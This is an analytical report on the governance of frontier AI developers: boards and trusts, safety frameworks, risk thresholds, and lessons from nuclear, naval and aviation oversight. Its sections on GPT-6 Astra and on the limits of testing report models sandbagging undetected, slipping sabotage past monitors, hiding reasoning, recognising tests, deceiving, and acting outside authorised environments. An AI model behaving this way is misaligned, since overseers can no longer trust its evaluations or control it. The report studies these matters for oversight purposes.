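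They prefer Anthropic's design because it has what they call a kill switch, which lets a large majority of stockholders end the trust and remove its directors. Fried expects the trustees to back down before investors use it.

The evidence for this argument is thin. It comes from three companies, of which one is an ice cream company and another had not yet faced a crisis when the argument was made. Unilever's share price had many causes over those months, so the guardians probably do not account for the whole loss. The OpenAI case is also ambiguous because the directors may not have acted because of safety concerns. Any board, even one elected by investors, could fire a popular chief executive without preparing for the reaction.

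A more basic reply is that the kill switch may prevent the decisions a company needs guardians to make. Stopping a dangerous but profitable model will cost investors money, and trustees who back down whenever investors object will stop only the models that investors were willing to lose. Guardians who never risk a revolt may therefore not achieve much, although Fried and Reiter are right that provoking one may achieve nothing.

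*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had not published enough detail to settle the question. A follow-up, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, read the charter as preventing the company from disempowering the trust while the trust's special shares existed, but said that this reading seemed crazy. The public has little reason to rely on the trust when careful readers disagree this much about who can abolish it.

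Fried and Reiter wrote before the founders received their 50.1%, and the share listing has since changed who can overrule the trust. If the founders and employees can do so together, as thezvi concludes, the managers and staff whom the trustees are supposed to check are also the people most able to remove them. A revolt by outside investors would be less likely to succeed, but the trust would also be weaker in any dispute with Amodei and his colleagues. A founder who cares about safety may still use the same votes to protect the trust from outside investors.

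Fried and Reiter's paper notes that neither Sutskever nor Mira Murati, who also left OpenAI to found a company, chose to appoint guardians. This may show only that founders prefer to keep control.

### Three conditions from Meta's Oversight Board

Meta launched the Oversight Board in 2019 to review its decisions about what people may post. In *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, board members Yoshino and Lemos (2026) propose three conditions for effective oversight. The overseers must be independent and represent different parts of the world. They must apply standards that the company cannot change for its own convenience. And they must publish their decisions, their reasons and the company's response.

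Yoshino and Lemos say independence includes secure funding, control over who joins the body and the power to make binding decisions. OpenAI's safety committee does well on binding decisions, since it can halt a release. But it belongs to a foundation that owns a quarter of the company, so a long halt could reduce the foundation's wealth. Anthropic's trustees have no such stake, but they cannot make decisions about models. Yoshino and Lemos also criticise the trustees' one-year terms. A trustee who needs reappointment every year has a reason to avoid quarrels with anyone who influences the choice. Anthropic selects trustees for expertise in fields such as AI safety and national security, which does little to represent people outside the United States who would share the risk.

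OpenAI's memorandum with California comes closest to a standard the company cannot change alone. But Fried suspects OpenAI would ask for new terms if the structure interfered with a share listing. Anthropic's charter commits it to developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit, a purpose broad enough that both sides in a dispute over a model could claim to be following it.

Both companies are weakest on openness. In July 2026 Yoshino and Lemos wrote that Anthropic's trust worked in "near-total opacity" and that its governing agreement was not public. The October filing gave far more detail on the share classes and the board, but investors who know how the trust votes still do not know what it has advised or why. Aprill makes a similar complaint about OpenAI, which has to publish little about how its directors govern.

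The Oversight Board has a respectable record, but at a much easier task. It has issued more than 200 decisions, and its rulings on whether a post stays up are binding on Meta. By the Board's count, Meta has adopted about 75% of its more than 300 recommendations at least in part. But removing or restoring one post costs Meta almost nothing, whereas withholding a frontier model could cost a developer billions. The Board's binding rulings also cover posts, not the design of Meta's products, so they are weak evidence of whether a company would obey an order to cancel a product.

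Its procedures would still be useful to AI developers. Yoshino and Lemos recommend fixed, staggered terms, removal only for cause, funding the company cannot withdraw, and a duty to act, which would make it harder for guardians to do too little by staying silent. Published reasons would help with the opposite problem, because employees who can read why a model is dangerous are less likely to side automatically with the chief executive who wants to sell it. Some evidence, such as instructions for an attack the model had discovered, would have to stay secret, but a developer could publish the conclusion and let a few cleared employees check the rest.

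## Deciding whether a model is safe enough

A board that can stop a release needs a way to decide when to do so. Most frontier developers describe their method in a frontier safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The full process has seven steps. The company sets a tolerable level of risk, tests the model for dangerous capabilities, and applies safeguards. Its engineers write a safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough, and other people look for faults in it. Someone then decides whether to release the model, and the company monitors how it behaves in use.

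The people who build a model should not do all of this themselves. Many banks and other large companies divide such work according to the three-lines model, which the Institute of Internal Auditors publishes. The first line builds and runs the product. The second line consists of risk managers, who advise the builders and challenge them. The third line is internal audit, which checks whether everyone else's risk management works and reports to the board instead of the chief executive. An AI developer could apply the model like this:

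| Step | Main owner | Others involved |
|---|---|---|
| Set a tolerable risk | The board | Risk managers propose a level and defend it |
| Test for dangerous capabilities | The builders | Risk managers set the thresholds and repeat some tests |
| Apply safeguards | The builders | Risk managers hire people to attack them |
| Write the safety case | The builders | Risk managers say what evidence it needs |
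| Challenge the safety case | Risk managers | Outside experts |
| Decide | A named executive | The board can overrule the decision |
| Watch the model in use | The builders | Risk managers compare events with the safety case |

Internal audit owns none of these steps, so it can examine all of them without checking its own work.

### The release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 shows most of these steps. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before release for a model that reaches a "High" level of dangerous capability, and also during development for one that reaches "Critical". A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack when given only a general goal.

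OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. However, OpenAI does not say what probability of such harm it would accept, as Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the company tested its model Astra. Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. The answers might have been in its training data, so OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then had it attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it broke into both. OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first Critical model.

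The safeguards had to stop criminals from misusing Astra and stop Astra from attacking anything on its own. In tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests for hacking help, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Refusals cannot be the only safeguard, because people can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. This figure is not an estimate of the real risk, because repeated attempts are not independent and OpenAI also scans requests and restricts suspicious accounts.

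To test whether Astra would misbehave on its own, OpenAI gave it very hard hacking exercises and left the surrounding security systems as tempting targets. Astra never targeted those systems, while another model, Sol, did so in 56% of tests when run without its usual safeguards. OpenAI also added automated monitors that read the model's reasoning and actions and can stop it. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's internal monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

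OpenAI determined on 7 August that Astra might be Critical, delayed parts of its development, and released it 27 days later. OpenAI's leaders, who can decide without their internal advisory group, judged that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Without a number for how much risk is tolerable, outsiders cannot tell how close the decision was.

The last step, watching the model in use, has become harder. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra controls its written reasoning better than Sol and is less likely to reveal incriminating information in it. Astra broke fewer safety rules than Sol in ordinary tests, but when testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without detection and sometimes got sabotage past the monitors. A safety case that relies on reading a model's reasoning becomes weaker as models get better at hiding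 that reasoning.

OpenAI's process can also end in a decision not to release a model. The company cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it did badly on alignment tests (Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*). The model was more likely than earlier ones to deceive and to exceed its instructions. The cancellation is better evidence of restraint than any written policy, because OpenAI gave up a product. Jackson gives OpenAI credit but argues that a private company should not make this decision.

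### How much risk is tolerable

Özcan writes in *Establishing AI risk thresholds* that government agencies commonly define the acceptable level of risk in nuclear power, aviation, food and medicine, weighing a technology's benefits against its dangers. AI developers mostly decide for themselves what level of risk is acceptable.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of a one in 10,000 chance of serious core damage per reactor per year. If all 95 American commercial reactors were at that level, the country could expect one such accident about every 105 years. Core damage does not necessarily harm the public, because the building around the reactor is designed to hold in the radiation. International guidance sets a stricter target of one in 100,000 for new plants.

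For airliners, the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance says each type of catastrophic failure should have a probability of no more than about one in a billion per flight hour. Regulators derived this limit from past accident rates. Airliners had been having about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of onboard systems caused roughly a tenth of them. To keep new aircraft from doing worse, regulators decided that all system failures together could cause at most one serious accident per ten million hours. They assumed that an airliner had about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the allowance equally among them, which gave each a limit of one in a billion.

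None of the 12 AI developers that Stelling and colleagues studied expresses its risk tolerance as a probability combined with a severity. xAI gives a severity for misuse, more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but no probability. A nuclear engineer can estimate the chance of core damage by combining the measured failure rates of pumps, valves and generators. Nobody has comparable data on how often a model will help someone build a weapon, so any probability a developer gave would rest heavily on expert judgement.

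A rough risk target would still be useful because a company would have to state how much risk it is willing to impose on other people. It would also show how risks add up across the industry. If five developers each accept a one-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe per year, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in ten years is about 5% (1 − 0.999⁵⁰). A level of risk that seems cautious for one company may be unacceptable for the whole industry, which is a good reason for governments to set the target.

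### The limits of testing

Testing alone cannot demonstrate very low failure rates. If a system has an unknown probability p of failing each independent trial, its chance of passing n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence is the solution to (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. When p is small, this is about 3/n, because ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

To show by testing alone that a failure happens less than once in a billion flight hours, a manufacturer would need about three billion hours without that failure. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take 1,000 years to fly that many.

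AI developers can run tests much faster, but their models also do far more work. A thousand tests without a failure show only that the failure rate is probably below 0.3%. If the model did a million similar tasks a day, it could fail up to 3,000 times a day and still be consistent with those tests. OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 internal coding tasks to look for misaligned behaviour. Even finding none would have shown only that the failure rate was probably below about one in 18,000 tasks, and Astra did get serious flags, though roughly half as many as Sol.

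The formula also assumes that the tests are a random sample of real use, but criminals search for the few prompts that work and then share them.

Aircraft engineers demonstrate failure rates of one in a billion hours by combining tests with knowledge of the design. Suppose an aircraft has two hydraulic systems, each of which fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours. The manufacturer can demonstrate each system's rate with about 300,000 hours of testing without a failure, whereas demonstrating the combined rate directly would take 30 billion. It must also show that nothing is likely to disable both systems at once. In 1989, debris from a broken engine disabled all three hydraulic systems on a United Airlines DC-10.

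An engineer designing a machine chooses where to put each hydraulic line. AI developers know much less about why their models work, because nobody chose the individual weights of the neural network. They can still apply ordinary engineering to the systems around the model, such as by isolating networks and limiting the model's permissions. They can also combine several safeguards, but these may fail for the same reason. For example, a monitor built from a similar model may miss the same attack that fools the model it is monitoring.

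Test results are even weaker evidence if the model can recognise tests. If a model recognises 90% of its tests and always behaves well in those, only 100 of 1,000 clean results are evidence of how it behaves in real use, so the upper bound on its failure rate rises from 0.3% to 3%. If it recognises every test, the results give no useful upper bound. The developer usually doesn't know what share of tests the model recognises.

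This problem is growing. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi thinks it is safe to assume that future versions will always know when they are being tested, unless OpenAI changes course. That goes beyond the evidence. A model that recognises a test may still behave the same way outside it, but the developer now has to show that it does. Monitoring the model's real work can help because there is no test to recognise, but it may find a failure only after the harm has begun.

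### From test results to a safety case

A safety case combines test results with other knowledge about a system. British nuclear regulation formally introduced the method in 1965. A safety case starts with a claim, such as "releasing this model will not help amateurs carry out major cyberattacks", and breaks it into smaller claims that engineers can support with evidence. For example, the model might refuse such requests, monitors might catch most attempts that get past the refusals, and security might keep thieves from copying the weights. The safety case should state its assumptions so that critics can challenge them.

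Safety cases for AI generally argue that the model cannot cause a given harm, that safeguards would prevent the harm even if the model tried to cause it, or that the model is unlikely to try. Once a model is as good at hacking as Astra, the developer can no longer argue that it is incapable and must rely on its safeguards and the model's alignment, which are harder to demonstrate.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises how AI researchers have adopted safety cases. In other industries, engineers begin a safety case when they begin the design and update it until the system is retired. AI researchers have mostly treated it as an argument about a finished model, written when the company wants to release the model. The paper argues that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions throughout development, "not because when planes are tested they do not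 crash".

A safety case written at the end can become what engineers call "paper safety", a document that justifies a decision the company has already made. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has similarly argued that safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues think a proper safety case keeps the focus on gathering evidence.

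The proposed remedy starts with a list of hazards. The developer first tries to remove each hazard completely. If that is impossible, the developer makes the harm less likely or less severe, then records the remaining risk. A named risk owner either accepts that risk or pays for more work. A hazard log tracks all this and provides the evidence for the safety case.

Feakins and colleagues use weapons knowledge as an example. A model learns about dangerous chemistry and biology from its training data, which is too large for anyone to clean completely. The developer therefore trains the model to refuse dangerous requests. Because that training is imperfect, the developer also teaches the model to reason about safety rules before it answers. Someone then has to accept the risk that remains, including any side effects of the training, such as a greater tendency to flatter users.

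This would be a clear improvement, because it would make a developer consider hazards while it could still change the training. It would not solve the measurement problem. Feakins and colleagues expect many quantitative methods from older industries to struggle with AI. Multiplying probability by severity also gives little guidance when the possible harm is human extinction, because even a tiny probability produces an enormous risk. British regulators avoid this problem by requiring companies to reduce a risk until any further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. If an AI developer applied this rule without a regulator, it would itself be weighing its own costs against other people's lives.

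### A certificate the schedule cannot override

Under the US Navy's SUBSAFE programme, people who are not responsible for the schedule have the power to reject a safety argument. The Navy created the programme in December 1963, after the submarine Thresher sank during a deep dive on 10 April, killing all 129 people on board. The Navy's inquiry concluded that a pipe had probably failed and flooded the engine room, and that the crew could not empty the ballast tanks fast enough to surface.

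The programme separates three jobs. A programme manager is responsible for a submarine's cost and schedule. A technical authority sets the engineering standards and decides which designs and repairs are acceptable, and the manager may choose only from those. A separate safety and quality office checks that the work complied. They rely on measurements, test records and other objective evidence, not on an experienced engineer's assurance that a weld is good. If the evidence for a critical part is missing, the technical authority can withhold certification, even if the submarine is late.

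Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat, or one every three years. It has lost one since, the Scorpion in 1968, which did not have SUBSAFE certification. Better technology and training probably explain some of the improvement, but the contrast is large.

No AI developer is known to have an equivalent of the Navy's independent power to withhold approval on safety grounds. OpenAI's advisory group can only make recommendations. Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's framework, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision together, and Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether that officer was meant to make decisions or challenge them. A developer could copy the Navy by giving a chief safety engineer the power to withhold approval and keeping that engineer's budget and job outside the product teams' control.

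The certificate would be harder to copy. SUBSAFE deals with two well-understood problems, keeping water out and getting back to the surface, and its engineers know what a sound weld looks like. An AI company's technical authority would often have to decide without an agreed standard. It could still refuse certification whenever the builders failed to produce the evidence they had promised, and it would not need a complete theory of AI safety to do so.

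### Why developers need internal audit

Even a strong technical authority may come to share the builders' assumptions or stop enforcing its own rules. Jonas Schuett, who studies AI governance, argues in *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2023) that companies need a permanent team to check for this. Dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly and go unnoticed, and harm is difficult to prevent once a model is in use. Schuett thinks internal auditors could find risk management that does not work, give the board a more accurate picture than it gets from executives, and serve as a contact for whistleblowers.

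Under OpenAI's monitoring procedure, for example, staff are expected to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is a false alarm. An auditor could pick 50 such alerts at random and check how often staff paused the activity. Executives who only see a description of the procedure would not know if staff were ignoring it.

Internal auditors work for the company, which can underfund them or hire people who don't understand AI. They may also check whether staff filled in the right forms without checking whether the safeguards work. External audit addresses some of these problems, but internal auditors are there every day and can see material the company would hesitate to show outsiders. Schuett admits that internal audit may not be enough, but considers it an obvious first step.

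### How the frameworks score

Seven of the 12 developers that Stelling and colleagues assessed, including OpenAI and Meta, scored zero for internal audit. Their December 2025 evaluation used 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each criterion from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment, and gave less credit for wording such as "may consider". They weighted the criteria by importance within four areas, and each area counts for a quarter of the total.

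| Developer | Total | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Reducing risks | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| Meta | 21% | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% |
| xAI | 16% | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% |
| Median of all 12 | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% |
| Best score on every criterion | 54% | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% |

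Among the others, G42 of the United Arab Emirates scored 24%, Microsoft and Amazon each scored 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. A company that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The gap is widest in governance, where developers could adopt methods that banks and power companies have used for decades. In risk analysis, copying the best commitments would still earn only 39%, which suggests that some of the necessary methods do not exist yet.

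All the developers scored below 25% on defining tolerable risk, and none scored above 10% on looking for kinds of danger not already listed. The median score for measures against losing control of a model was 6%. Several frameworks also let a company judge its risk against what competitors are doing. If one developer weakens its safeguards, the others can argue that weakening theirs adds little danger.

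These scores measure what companies promise in writing, not what they do, so a careless company with a well-written policy could outscore a careful one with a brief policy. xAI promised to share its test results but released Grok 4 without a report on the model. SaferAI, which carried out the evaluation, had also helped G42 write its framework, which is a reason for some caution about G42's third place. The rankings also depend on the method. AI Lab Watch, which considers more than the frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

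### How the frameworks changed in 2026

Anthropic's 34% applies to a policy it has since replaced. The earlier version committed the company to pausing if it could not make its models acceptably safe, whatever its competitors did. The third version, from February 2026, dropped that commitment. The July revision of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that if a careful developer paused alone, the least careful developers would set the pace. The company now separates what it plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

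Anthropic recommends considerably more for the industry than it promises to do itself. For a model that could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new biological weapon, it recommends that the industry have security roughly equal to RAND's SL4. In its own plan, Anthropic promises to extend its existing protections to more kinds of misuse and to advise policymakers, but it does not promise SL4.

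The new policy defines some thresholds more precisely, including one for AI that automates AI research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that probably include automation. If a normal year's progress equaled a ninefold increase in computing power, a year at double speed would equal an 81-fold increase.

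Anthropic also added Risk Reports, which assess the overall danger from its models, and public roadmaps of safety goals. At least one independent outside expert must review the Risk Reports for its most capable models. The person who led the rewrite says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some of the old requirements were distorting the company's safety work. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research organisation GovAI welcomes the extra openness but notes that most of it is still self-reporting, and worries that rivals will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. GovAI still prefers honesty about constraints to promises that a company won't keep.

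That is reasonable, but a public promise to pause also made it embarrassing not to pause. Anthropic admits that it had not yet faced the situation it feared, having to pause alone while others raced ahead. Its later decision to delay training by at least six weeks shows that it can still slow down without a binding rule, but outsiders can no longer hold it to such a rule.

OpenAI has moved towards checking models earlier. In August it said its Preparedness Framework was no longer broad enough and that it would require stronger evidence of alignment throughout training. A model must now pass an alignment evaluation before staff can use it internally. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out protections for research, internal use and public release, and introduced safety cases. This partly answers Feakins and colleagues, provided the engineers' findings can still change how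 OpenAI trains the model.

Google DeepMind's 2025 revision, the most recent in the evaluation, was weaker or vaguer than the previous version in several respects. In the previous version, the company promised to update safety cases through further testing. In the new one, it says only that it may update them if it considers this necessary. It also replaced the names of three internal oversight bodies with the phrase "appropriate governance function".

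Frameworks now also have some legal force. California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish a framework and follow it since 1 January 2026 (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, 2026). Developers that sign the EU's code of practice must define tiers of risk, including at least one that no current model has reached. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May to meet these rules, covers models the company has released and some risks from models it uses internally. A legal duty to follow a framework gives companies more reason to word it vaguely, because a promise to "consider" a pause is harder to break than a promise to pause.

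## What is asked of leaders

In January 2027 Anthropic's chief executive will decide whether the company's security work has gone well enough to start training its next model. OpenAI's leaders decide whether safeguards have sufficiently reduced a risk they have never quantified. No framework removes the need for such judgements, so boards that appoint these leaders and regulators that rely on them need some way to tell whether the leaders are fit to decide.

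Critics and insiders ask leaders to understand the technical danger, be candid with those who oversee them, accept delay and lost revenue, and listen to bad news from their staff.

### What would count as evidence

Yudkowsky asked for technical understanding, which he called alignment mindset. Jacob Coxon, who worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, thinks many people at OpenAI lack it. In his view they "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. Samuel Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic, wrote that the most senior employees of AI developers are the most worried.

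A leader who understands the danger should be able to say what would make the company stop, which is harder than expressing worry. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic gave his personal answer in an interview quoted beneath Carlsmith's *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic* (2025). He would stop if a model could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If the signs were unclear, he would ask what a pause could achieve, since rivals might follow the company's example or might dismiss it and carry on. He did not think he could name in advance a test score that would settle the matter.

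Candour matters because overseers see mostly what executives show them. OpenAI's board cited a lack of candour when it dismissed Altman in 2023. In September 2026 Greg Casar, a member of Congress, wrote to Amodei that Anthropic's answers about its models' break-ins were insufficient. He complained that the company had withheld the logs and had not said how often in the past year its internal models had acted outside their authorised environment (Rep. Casar's office, 2026). Anthropic may have good reasons to keep logs of a cyberattack private, but a count would be of little use to hackers. A candid leader would give the number or explain that the company does not know it.

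Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's research on aligning superintelligence, made the best-known complaint about revenue when he resigned in May 2024. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (quoted in Axios, *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit*, 2024). Amodei says Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. thezvi replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the company sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't.

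Anthropic's six-week training delay is hard to assess from outside. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on a software engineer's blog, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original start date. The author still believes that something moved, because Anthropic had already told investors about a delay in its October filing, where a false statement carries legal risk. But the company's new products still came out in September and November. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, though the announcement may explain only part of the rise because index funds had to buy the stock that day. Even so, investors did not punish the delay, so it is weak evidence of how a leader would behave if they did. OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence,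 since customers could see that they never got the product.

Carlsmith, a philosopher who joined Anthropic to help write the principles its models follow, notes that employees with equity lose money when they choose safety over sales, and that leaders have the most equity and the most influence. One commenter thought people who assess a model's safety should refuse shares. An Anthropic employee replied that shares hardly affected their decisions, and that colleagues' opinions and having a secure, high-status job influenced them more. Carlsmith decided to accept equity for now. A company could avoid the problem by paying the people who make safety decisions the same total amount, all in cash.

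The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which writes nuclear safety standards, expects managers to encourage staff to report problems. At an AI company, outsiders can at least see whether staff may criticise their employer. Before joining Anthropic, Carlsmith agreed that he would need the company's approval only to publish about his own work there, which left him free to write that the company might help to cause human extinction. Daniel Kokotajlo, by contrast, refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left OpenAI in 2024 so that he could still criticise the company, according to El Observador's *La lista de investigadores que dejaron OpenAI y Anthropic con advertencias públicas* (2026). Freedom to publish does not prove that leaders listen, so a board would also want examples of decisions that changed after a junior employee objected.

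### How other industries test their managers

US aviation rules require an airline to name an accountable executive who answers for its safety and also has final authority over its operations and control of its money and staff. The airline must also fill five management posts: director of safety, director of operations, chief pilot, director of maintenance and chief inspector. A first-time chief pilot needs an airline transport licence and at least three years as captain of a large aircraft within the previous six. The director of safety must be qualified by training and experience, but the rules set no minimum number of years. The airline must tell the regulator within ten days if someone new takes any of these posts or one becomes vacant.

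Britain regulates changes to a nuclear operator's organisation as well as the people in it. Condition 36 of a nuclear site licence requires the operator to keep enough money and competent staff to run the site safely, and to assess any reorganisation that might affect safety before carrying it out. Operators keep a list of the posts and skills they need, called the nuclear baseline. The regulator can order them to halt a change. OpenAI broke up Leike's team soon after he left. Under a similar condition, it would first have had to show who would take over the team's work and whether they had the skills and time.

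In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission must find an applicant technically qualified before it licenses a reactor. It reviews the company's management structure and the experience of its senior staff. The Atomic Energy Act also allows it to ask about an applicant's character. It did so after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, when the owner wanted to restart the undamaged reactor at the site. Cheating by operators in licensing exams prolonged the hearings on the managers' competence and integrity. In 1984 the former operating company pleaded guilty to a criminal charge over falsified leak tests at the damaged reactor. The undamaged reactor stayed shut until October 1985.

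The IAEA's 2016 standard, *Leadership and Management for Safety*, goes further than checking managers when they are appointed. It requires senior managers to make safety an overriding priority and to commission regular assessments of their own leadership, including independent ones. The standard does not automatically bind a country's operators, and leadership is harder to inspect than a pilot's licence. But an assessor can interview staff in private and compare their accounts with what the managers believe.

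AI companies could adopt the aviation rules fairly quickly. A minimum number of years of experience would be harder to set, because nobody has worked for long with models as capable as today's. A developer could instead require its head of safety to have found serious faults in earlier models, or to have halted a project in another dangerous industry.

### Rickover's reactors

Admiral Hyman Rickover ran the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme from the late 1940s until 1982. He held posts in both the Navy and the civilian agency in charge of atomic energy, which made it hard for either to overrule him on reactor safety.

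Rickover personally interviewed the officers who applied to run his reactors. Jimmy Carter wrote in his memoirs that when he applied, he proudly told Rickover he had come 59th in a class of 820 at the Naval Academy. Rickover asked whether he had done his best. Carter admitted that he hadn't always, and Rickover asked, "Why not?" Carter got the job. Such a question tests whether applicants will tell a powerful man an unflattering truth, as they may later have to do about a reactor.

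Captains of nuclear ships wrote directly to Rickover about their reactors, outside the normal chain of command. His representatives at shipyards and suppliers also reported to him, so a local manager could not hide a problem by leaving it out of a summary. At headquarters, he read carbon copies of his staff's letters. He expected engineers to master technical details, and he knew enough to question the engineers himself.

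The Navy says it has never had a reactor accident, and most of that record dates from after Rickover's retirement. An executive order in 1982, which Congress later wrote into law, preserved the director's joint position and set a term of eight years, longer than most officials who might press for a shortcut stay in office. Much of what he built therefore did not depend on him. But his standing with Congress was personal. It kept him in office long past the usual retirement age, and few people could challenge him. In 1985 the Secretary of the Navy censured him for accepting gifts worth more than $60,000 from General Dynamics, a submarine builder whose work he had overseen.

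An AI developer could copy Rickover's direct reporting without the rest of his approach. Engineers who test models might write every week to both the chief executive and a director, so that neither could later claim ignorance. Copying Rickover's personal authority would be riskier, because the company would need to find someone with his knowledge and would then have no way to correct that person.

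### How deference to a captain kills

On 27 March 1977, two Boeing 747s collided on a foggy runway in Tenerife, killing 583 people. The KLM captain, Jacob Veldhuyzen van Zanten, was one of the airline's most senior instructors. When he first moved the throttles forward, his first officer pointed out that they had no clearance from air traffic control. The captain told him to ask for it. The controller gave them the route to fly after take-off, but not permission to take off. The captain started down the runway while the first officer was still reading the route back.

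The first officer did not object again. Two radio messages that might have stopped the aircraft overlapped and came through badly. The flight engineer heard enough to ask whether the Pan Am aircraft was still on the runway. The captain said it was clear, and neither colleague pressed him. Seconds later they saw the Pan Am aircraft in front of them. Dutch investigators gave the ambiguous radio messages more weight than the Spanish inquiry did, but both of the captain's colleagues had noticed something that should have stopped him.

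Other accidents have followed the same pattern as Tenerife. In 1994 the US National Transportation Safety Board reviewed 37 major airline accidents in which the crew's actions played a part. The captain was flying in more than 80% of them, although captains and first officers usually take turns. It is harder for a first officer to correct a captain than the reverse, and in 31 of the 37 accidents crew members failed to monitor or challenge a mistake.

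Crew resource management is training meant to help junior crew members speak up and captains listen. NASA held an influential workshop on the subject in 1979, and United Airlines began a full programme in 1981. Junior crew members learn to state a concern, propose an action and ask the captain to agree, then to insist if the captain brushes them off. Captains still make the final decision, but they learn to ask for doubts before they announce it. Crews practise in simulators and review their behaviour afterwards.

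Eduardo Salas and colleagues reviewed 58 evaluations of this training in 2001. Participants generally liked it, and many studies found better attitudes and teamwork. But the reviewers could not establish that it prevented accidents, because airline accidents are too rare and too many other things changed over the same years. Robert Helmreich and colleagues had found in 1999 that the training's effects on attitudes fade without refresher courses, and that a few pilots reject it. The captain of the DC-10 that lost all its hydraulics in 1989 credited the training with helping his crew, and an instructor travelling as a passenger, to reach an airport. Of the 296 people on board, 184 survived. This case is impressive, but it does not show how many crashes the training has prevented.

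An AI company takes days or weeks to decide whether to release a model, so a worried engineer has more time to object than a flight engineer had, but also faces pressure from a launch date and a good deal of money at stake. A chief executive could ask the people who tested the model to speak before any senior manager does, and have someone write down each objection and the answer to it. This works only if the testers know the model as well as a first officer knows the aircraft.

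### Coxon's resignation

Coxon announced on 8 September 2026 that he was leaving Anthropic, where he had worked on pretraining for four months. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left two months before any of his equity would have vested. That makes it hard to dismiss his warning as an attempt to raise the company's value.

Jacob Coxon accused both of his former employers of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He thought Anthropic's leaders understood the danger well but felt they had to build superintelligence first because they believed nobody else would act responsibly. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up* reports that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors, but he feared what it would do as the pressure grew. According to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω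 φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026), which draws on the Wall Street Journal, he considered the company's safety work sincere but no longer thought any developer could build AGI responsibly without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown.

Two of Anthropic's team leaders publicly supported him. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10% and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. He added that he considered the risk from present models low (Financial Express, *'I resigned from Anthropic'*, 2026). Marks wrote that researchers had no reliable way to align such systems, only methods that nudge them towards better behaviour.

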